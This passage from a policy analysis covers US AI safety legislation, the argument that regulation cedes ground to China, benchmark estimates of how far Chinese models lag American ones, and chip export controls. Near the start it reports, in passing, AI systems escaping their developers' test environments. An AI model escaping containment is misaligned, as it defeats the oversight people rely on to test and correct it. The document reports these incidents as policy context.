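By then the sponsors were using the language of competition to promote regulation. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by her office, Rep. Lori Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Scott Franklin,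 a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would spare start-ups. They treated competitiveness as a condition the bill had to meet and asserted that it did, but none of them tried to show that the rules would not slow the United States in its competition with China.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte still hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a combined bill on the House floor in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". The original draft would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, which is enough to explain a delay without the argument about competition with China.

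The administration got its own agreement first, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, the voluntary auditing pact, on 29 September. It is hard to credit the Accord to the competition argument alone, because the companies were also under pressure at the time over a series of incidents in which their systems had escaped test environments. The Accord does narrow the dispute. Companies that accept outside auditors voluntarily can't easily argue that outside auditing itself would make the US lose the race with China, so their objection has to be to audits that a government can enforce.

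### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

Trahan's outline of 19 November turned the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor. According to Politico reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues, she was also adding audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

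Three other House members released an outline of a rival bill the same day, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, comes from Utah and said that the bill leaves room for her state to set safeguards of its own. None of the three mentioned China in announcing it. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, which would have a federal standards agency lead the testing of models.)

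Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only by convincing a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore support federal safety rules and still want relief from some state rules.

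Since the 2024 fight, Wiener has won a House seat, and he wants federal safety standards that independent bodies verify. Ro Khanna, who worried in 2024 that SB 1047 would punish developers and stifle innovation, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

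House members from both parties also launched an AI safety caucus in November to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Lawmakers are using the annual defense bill to pursue chip restrictions. Mike Johnson, who warned in September that rushing AI safeguards would lose the race to China, supports adding the restrictions, as does the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. If every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

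### What voters have told pollsters

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, as Hendrix reports. The finding is awkward for politicians who oppose all regulation, but it doesn't address competition with China. Someone can want more regulation in general but oppose a particular rule if told it would make America lose its lead.

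The midterm exit polls have the same gap. Crowell & Moring cite one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues report from an NBC exit poll that more than half of voters said the two subjects weighed heavily on their choice. Neither account gives a sample size. The wording also combines two issues that voters may see very differently. Someone angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone afraid of rogue AI, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers that year.

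A survey experiment would be more informative. Pollsters could describe a safety rule to everyone, tell a random half that it would shorten American developers' lead over China by three months, and compare support between the two halves. Without a test like this, claims that voters have accepted or rejected the competition argument go beyond what these polls measured.

### Did the argument change the outcomes?

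| Case | Who invoked China | How the text changed | Outcome | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI, briefly | Weaker penalties and liability, exemption for cheap fine-tuning | Vetoed, September 2024 | Wrong test of risk, too little evidence |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI, in asking Washington to override state frontier rules | Milder than SB 1047 | Signed, September 2025 | Safety and industry growth can go together |
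| New York RAISE Act | Leading the Future | Release ban removed, fines cut | Signed, December 2025 | Common benchmark with California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic, which supported the bill | Unclear | Enacted, 2026 | Unclear |
| Utah HB 286 | The White House, in its general case against state laws | White House called the bill unfixable | Died in state Senate, 2026 | None from the Senate |
| Ten-year moratorium | Its supporters | Shortened, with exceptions, before the deal collapsed | Senate removed it, July 2025 | Child safety, powers of states |
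| Preemption in defense bill | Trump | None that won enough support | Left out, December 2025 | Federal overreach |
| Executive order | Trump | Spared child-safety laws | Signed, December 2025; stalled by June 2026 | Keeping pace with China |
| White House framework | Schruers praised its stress on US leadership | None | No statute | A light national standard |
| June 2026 draft and FRONTIER Act | Sponsors, who cited competitiveness and "adversaries" in favor of the bill | Narrower preemption, then a proposed floor | Pending, December 2026 | No decision yet |
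| White House Accord | Trump, in a post that month | Voluntary from the start | Signed, September 2026 | Companies to police themselves |

The competition argument has not been decisive. Three of the five state frontier bills became law despite it, and every attempt at preemption in Congress has failed so far. The argument was most effective where one official could act alone, as Trump did with his order. Even there, its effect is hard to isolate because he also had close ties to the companies that wanted the order.

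Stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A governor who vetoes a bill because its opponents might finance a rival will not say so in the veto message, and officials who fear China could use a general word like "innovation" instead. The changes to the texts are stronger evidence. In California they follow the objections about perjury, start-ups and open-source models almost item by item, and in New York they follow California's law. Ordinary lobbying about costs and consistency would have produced much the same amendments even if Chinese developers had been years behind.

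Congress's failure to pass any safety law also needs no special explanation. Wiener said in 2024 that, apart from banning TikTok, which has a Chinese owner, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to disagreements over definitions and scope, which have often been serious obstacles to legislation. Disputes over federalism and committee territory slowed the bills further.

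The competition argument probably had some effect on which bills people wrote. Sponsors now exempt small developers and promise to preserve American leadership without being asked, and SB 53 was far milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed. These cases can't settle how much of that caution comes from the China argument and how much from the industry's other objections. Utah's bill comes closest to being one that the argument defeated, and Fiefia's second attempt in 2027 will show whether the White House's opposition still sways a Republican legislature.

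## How far behind the United States are Chinese AI models?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ because testers use different tests, compare different models and convert scores into months differently. The Commerce Department's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind is a good place to start, because CAISI (2026) explained how it converted test results into that number.

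### How a test score becomes a number of months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for exams. When students take different exams, their percentage scores aren't comparable, because one exam may be harder than another. The method therefore estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the record of which questions each student answered correctly. CAISI treats AI models as the students and tasks from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, as the questions.

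In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and the five fields count equally.

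CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to one, so it succeeds about 93% of the time.

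The same difference in ability has less effect on easy tasks. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve that to 99%. Where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. The individual benchmarks follow this pattern:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
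| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

The tests in the last two rows have become too easy to distinguish the best models, so those rows alone make the gap look nearly closed.

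To express the gap in months rather than points, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's record-setting models, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

DeepSeek's own results point to a lag of only about two months. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. But V4 Pro was far behind on two held-out tests that CAISI included, whose questions developers shouldn't have been able to train on. These were PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private.

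DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests or reported only the tests on which the model did best, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick tests because V4 Pro failed them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the model's poor results on other tests.

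### Estimates from other testers

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model at the time and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The model data end in December 2025.

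Applying the same rule to newer scores, which Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 a little over four months behind the United States when it came out on 16 July. K3 scored 157.3. The first American model to score more than a point higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scored 158.6. Epoch did not publish this calculation.

Epoch's data contain no better Chinese model before September, so by the start of that month the lag had grown to about six months. Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when a Chinese developer releases something better. Journalists' estimates from the week of a big Chinese release will therefore tend to be low.

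Small changes to the rule also change the estimated gap. V4 Pro has an ECI score of 149.2, and GPT-5 has exactly 150. If scores within a point count as equal, V4 Pro was about six and a half months behind at its release. If V4 Pro must reach 150 to count as GPT-5's equal, it was eight and a half months behind.

Epoch AI found a similar difference when it compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, from January to May 2026. The average lag was four months if an open model counted as caught up whenever the closed model's advantage could plausibly be chance. It was six months if the open model needed the higher score. The average difference was eight ECI points, and the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so by that measure the lag is nearly seven months of progress. (This comparison is not strictly between countries,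 but nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the best American ones were closed.)

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier.

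The upper figure of seven months comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks, where a model has to carry a plan through many steps. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 and fell short of a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

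CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model's overall ability matches that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and that its cyber ability matches that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. The two institutes therefore agree that the lag is shorter for cyber ability, though they used different tasks. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were less than three months old.

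PortBench gives little support to Z.ai's claim, since GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. V4 Pro had scored 44% two months earlier, so the test shows no progress in software engineering among the leading Chinese models between April and June, even though CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The margins of error are around five points, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

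### Why a 3% gap and a six-month lag can both be right

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The 2.7% figure does not necessarily contradict a lag of six or eight months, because it is a different kind of measurement. It comes from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one.

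Arena's scores also work like chess ratings. The American model's 39-point advantage gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), which means voters would prefer its answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. Both models can answer many of the questions people ask a chatbot well, so the American model could have a small advantage on Arena and a large one on difficult programming.

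The 39-point gap is 2.7% of a score of roughly 1,450, but that percentage depends on where Arena chose to start its scale. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the gap would become almost 9%, even though each predicted vote would stay the same. Similarly, a day at 22°C is 10% warmer than one at 20°C when measured in Celsius, but only about 5% warmer in Fahrenheit.

Percentage gaps on Epoch's index can be misleading because its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 157.3, about 3% below the 162.5 of the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the same index, K3 was more than four months behind.

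Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also estimated the gap at 3% in October 2026. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports that the estimate had fallen from about 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article doesn't explain what the 3% is a percentage of. An earlier news report on the series, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, but doesn't give the calculation either.

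If the figure compares shares of correct answers, a score of zero at least has a clear meaning, which is no correct answers. But the percentage gap shrinks automatically as a test gets too easy. A model that gets 94% of answers right is only about 3% behind one that gets 97%, yet it makes twice as many mistakes. The gap's fall from 15% to 3% probably reflects real Chinese progress on whatever tests the analysts used, but it can't be converted into a lag in months without the underlying scores.

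### Kimi K3, before and after testing

Within a week of K3's release, headlines said China was closing the gap. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a "crucial crossroads". Bloomberg Intelligence's record-low 6% came out a day later, on 23 July, but that figure was for June, before K3 existed. The analysts linked it mainly to GLM-5.2's first place in a ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming work over many steps, and treated K3 as confirmation that this was not a one-off.

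On the same day, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, asking it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of the flaws, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20.

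K3 also attempted the 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3. The model's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark. They had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from each one.

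K3's results look worse than GLM-5.2's four-month cyber lag would suggest, probably because American progress came in a jump. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those advances. After such a jump, the lag can grow even while Chinese models improve, because they don't count as having caught up until they match the new American models.

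Claims that K3 had reached parity continued after the tests. In October, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg Businessweek's reporting, described K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Epoch's scores support the weaker claim that K3 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 from late May, which scored 157.7, but five points below Fable 5.

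Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an invented coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the experiment couldn't show which model was most capable, but the work cost $11.91 with K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5.

K3 was a real advance for Chinese developers. At release, it was about four months behind American models on a broad index, and it beat the previous best open-weight model on both cyber tests. But the first headlines were based on a coding ranking and a percentage for the previous month, neither of which measured whether K3 could do the hardest tasks that American models could.

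### The estimates from late 2026

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones if US companies stop Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs. The article starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, but it shows no calculation for the increase to nine.

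The article also relies on a report in The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defenses. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but the number nine can't be derived from it. The article's closest thing to a current measurement is Epoch's comparison, which put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware says the gap has probably widened since then, because Anthropic has released the stronger Fable 5.2.

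Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. This 28% gap comes less than two months after the reports of a 3% gap. The two percentages cannot be compared directly, because they come from different scales and the company had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

Other writers also put the gap at around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow closely behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months "across dozens of AI tests", which sounds like a composite index such as Epoch's. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it would be if each writer had tested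 the models separately.

Some Chinese experts think the gap is smaller. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. He gave no method, and his earlier figure is well above Epoch's estimates, which never exceeded 14 months from 2023 onward. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said in the same article that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. The results from CAISI and UK AISI fit that description.

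It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity since 2025, at least until the American jump in April. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, used other organizations' data to put the general lag of open models at four to eight months, and said it had narrowed over two years. But Epoch's average lag for open models was four months in early 2026, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put China behind, while people continued to describe it as "catching up". Chinese models keep reaching levels that American models reached months earlier, which can feel like catching up even when the lag stays the same.

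### Objections to the measurements

PortBench contributes to CAISI's finding that DeepSeek lags by eight months rather than two, but outsiders can't check it because it is unpublished. If CAISI released the questions, developers could train on them. ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation, shows nearly the same gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 as PortBench does. Epoch's own collection of benchmarks places V4 Pro just below GPT-5, the model CAISI matched it to. PortBench is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for CAISI's eight-month estimate.

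The United States government is also evaluating a rival country's models, and it has not always sounded neutral. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to CAISI's website. But CAISI has also published a result less favorable to American models. Its 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less to use than a comparable DeepSeek model, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

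Political bias could push CAISI's estimate either way, since an official might want a long lag to boast about American leadership or a short one to frighten Congress. The British institute has less at stake in the comparison, and its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 is about the same as the American one. CAISI's eight months is still toward the long end of the 2026 estimates, so a reader who distrusts it can use Epoch's figures instead.

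Unreleased models are a bigger problem because nobody outside the companies can correct for them. Companies sometimes withhold their best models for commercial or safety reasons, and Epoch AI thinks this may make its estimate of the gap too small. Chinese developers could be withholding models too. Testers compare release dates, which can differ from the dates when companies finish building their models. For example, if an American company spent two extra months testing a finished model before releasing it, the measured lead would fall by two months even though development had taken no longer. A shorter measured lead after a new safety rule would therefore be poor evidence that the rule had slowed development.

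A single score also obscures differences between fields, since a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling number. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%. Separate estimates for each field help, which is why GLM-5.2 has two estimated lags, one of six months and one of four.

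Estimates of the capability lag don't account for cost, because testers usually give each model the same amount of text to work with, not the same amount of money. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid about $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run the Chinese model about 45 times for the price of one run of the American model. Repeated attempts can make up for lower reliability when a wrong answer is easy to spot, but they don't help with tasks the model can't do at all.

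Price affects which models businesses use. The American start-up Polsia cut its AI spending from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, El Financiero reports, though its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had been the most-used model over the previous month on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. A capable model isn't always popular. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but CAISI found that a month after release it had less than 5% of the downloads that OpenAI's open-weight model had at the same point.

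These facts matter for whose AI the world will use, but they don't make the capability estimates wrong, and the competition argument's second premise is about capability. A lag of around six months is short enough to support that premise's claim that Chinese developers are close behind. Whether those developers could use a delay in American development to catch up depends on their chips and on how much they rely on American models.

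### Estimates by date and method

The rows are ordered by the date of the models or data. The table includes estimates of open-weight models because most leading Chinese models have been open-weight.

| Period | Estimate | Source | Comparison and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models each day, by ECI score |
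| January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI | Open and closed models, internal cyber tests |
| Late 2025 | 4 to 8 months | UK AISI | Open and closed models, other organizations' data |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | Stanford, in China Daily | Votes on pairs of anonymous answers |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, by ECI score |
| April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, item response theory on 16 benchmarks |
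| April 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek's data, in CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks the company chose |
| June 2026 | 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Calculation not given |
| June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | CAISI | GLM-5.2, item response theory |
| June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, 70 cyber tasks and simulated networks |
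| July 2026 | About 4 months, rising to 6 by September | Calculated from scores by Epoch AI | Kimi K3, Epoch's rule for ECI scores |
| July 2026 | No figure in months; well below the frontier | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, preliminary cyber tests |
| September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, method not given |
| October 2026 | 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Calculation not given |
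| October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | Expert's opinion |
| Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware | Forecast if limits on distillation work, no calculation |

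## What limits the pace of Chinese AI development?

Chinese developers would catch up during an American slowdown only if they could keep improving. Their progress depends on chips, money, researchers, electricity and data. It also depends on the outputs of American models, which American companies partly control.

Some of the people who build Chinese models doubt that China will pull ahead soon. In January 2026 Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave any Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, even though his company had raised money on the Hong Kong stock market that week, which gave him a reason to sound more confident. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at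 the Chinese technology company Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. He called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical obstacle. All three spoke before Kimi K3 came out, and none addressed what would happen if the Americans slowed down.

### How chips reach Chinese developers

Speakers at the same conference blamed a shortage of computing power. America's computing infrastructure is ten to a hundred times larger than China's, so Chinese companies use most of their computing power for current projects and have less left for experiments.

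The shortage is partly deliberate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* notes that since 2022 sellers have needed an American licence to ship China Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, decides who gets a licence. Its rules also apply to later resales and transfers abroad.

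BIS can loosen the controls by granting licences. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, so counting them as Chinese computing power would greatly overestimate it. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

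Smugglers have supplied some chips. Mint's 2025 article *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* valued the banned chips that had entered China since that April at $1 billion. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating it, then passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

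Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. The rule didn't mention Chinese companies renting time on chips in countries such as Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Some of those chips probably reached China illegally, but renting them appeared to be lawful.

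### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new Commerce Department rule targets this rental business. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with the precision of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

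That is very little computing power for a frontier developer, though it is a lot for an ordinary customer. If each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and is busy 40% of the time, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the training threshold in Utah's bill and the main House bill. A developer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run among small sites, because data centers that share a workload count together, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

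The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media platforms (Qazinform's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI chips*). Operators must check who ultimately owns their customers, and exporters must treat a data center's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

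How much the rule restricts Chinese developers will depend on how BIS applies it. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it could still approve large rentals. Few customers can have lost access by early December, because operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

The rule might also fail in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS now says its 2023 rule banned these rentals all along.

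Congress could remove that doubt through the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have circulated possible language from four chip bills. Under the updated version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, companies could never sell China the most advanced chips or let Chinese customers use them remotely. A statutory ban would also stop an administration from licensing such sales, as the current one did with the H200.

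Moonshot has a lot to lose because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. The person also said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

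This is a forecast from one anonymous source about a complete cutoff that hasn't happened. The rule seems to be having some effect, though. The Financial Times reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use.

### Chinese chips and memory

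Chinese developers could avoid the controls altogether by training on Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are the leading candidates. Tom's Hardware compares the forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Top computing speed (10^15 operations per second) | 2 | 35 to 50, depending on the task |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
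| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB per second | 19 to 22 TB per second |

On these figures, Huawei would need at least 17 chips to match one Rubin's computing speed, about five to match the rate at which it reads data from memory, and two to match its memory capacity. Chips can spend much of their time waiting for data, so comparing computing speed alone would exaggerate Huawei's disadvantage on some work.

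Huawei could compensate by using more chips if China could make enough of them. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, can't get the best manufacturing equipment because of American controls, and its capacity remains a bottleneck, according to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean summary of reporting by The Information. Neither SBS nor Tom's Hardware gives a figure for Huawei's output, so it is hard to tell how large the shortfall is.

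Training on domestic chips has become more realistic since 2025. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, LongCat was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter (Gul, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026), though that ranking measures use rather than capability.

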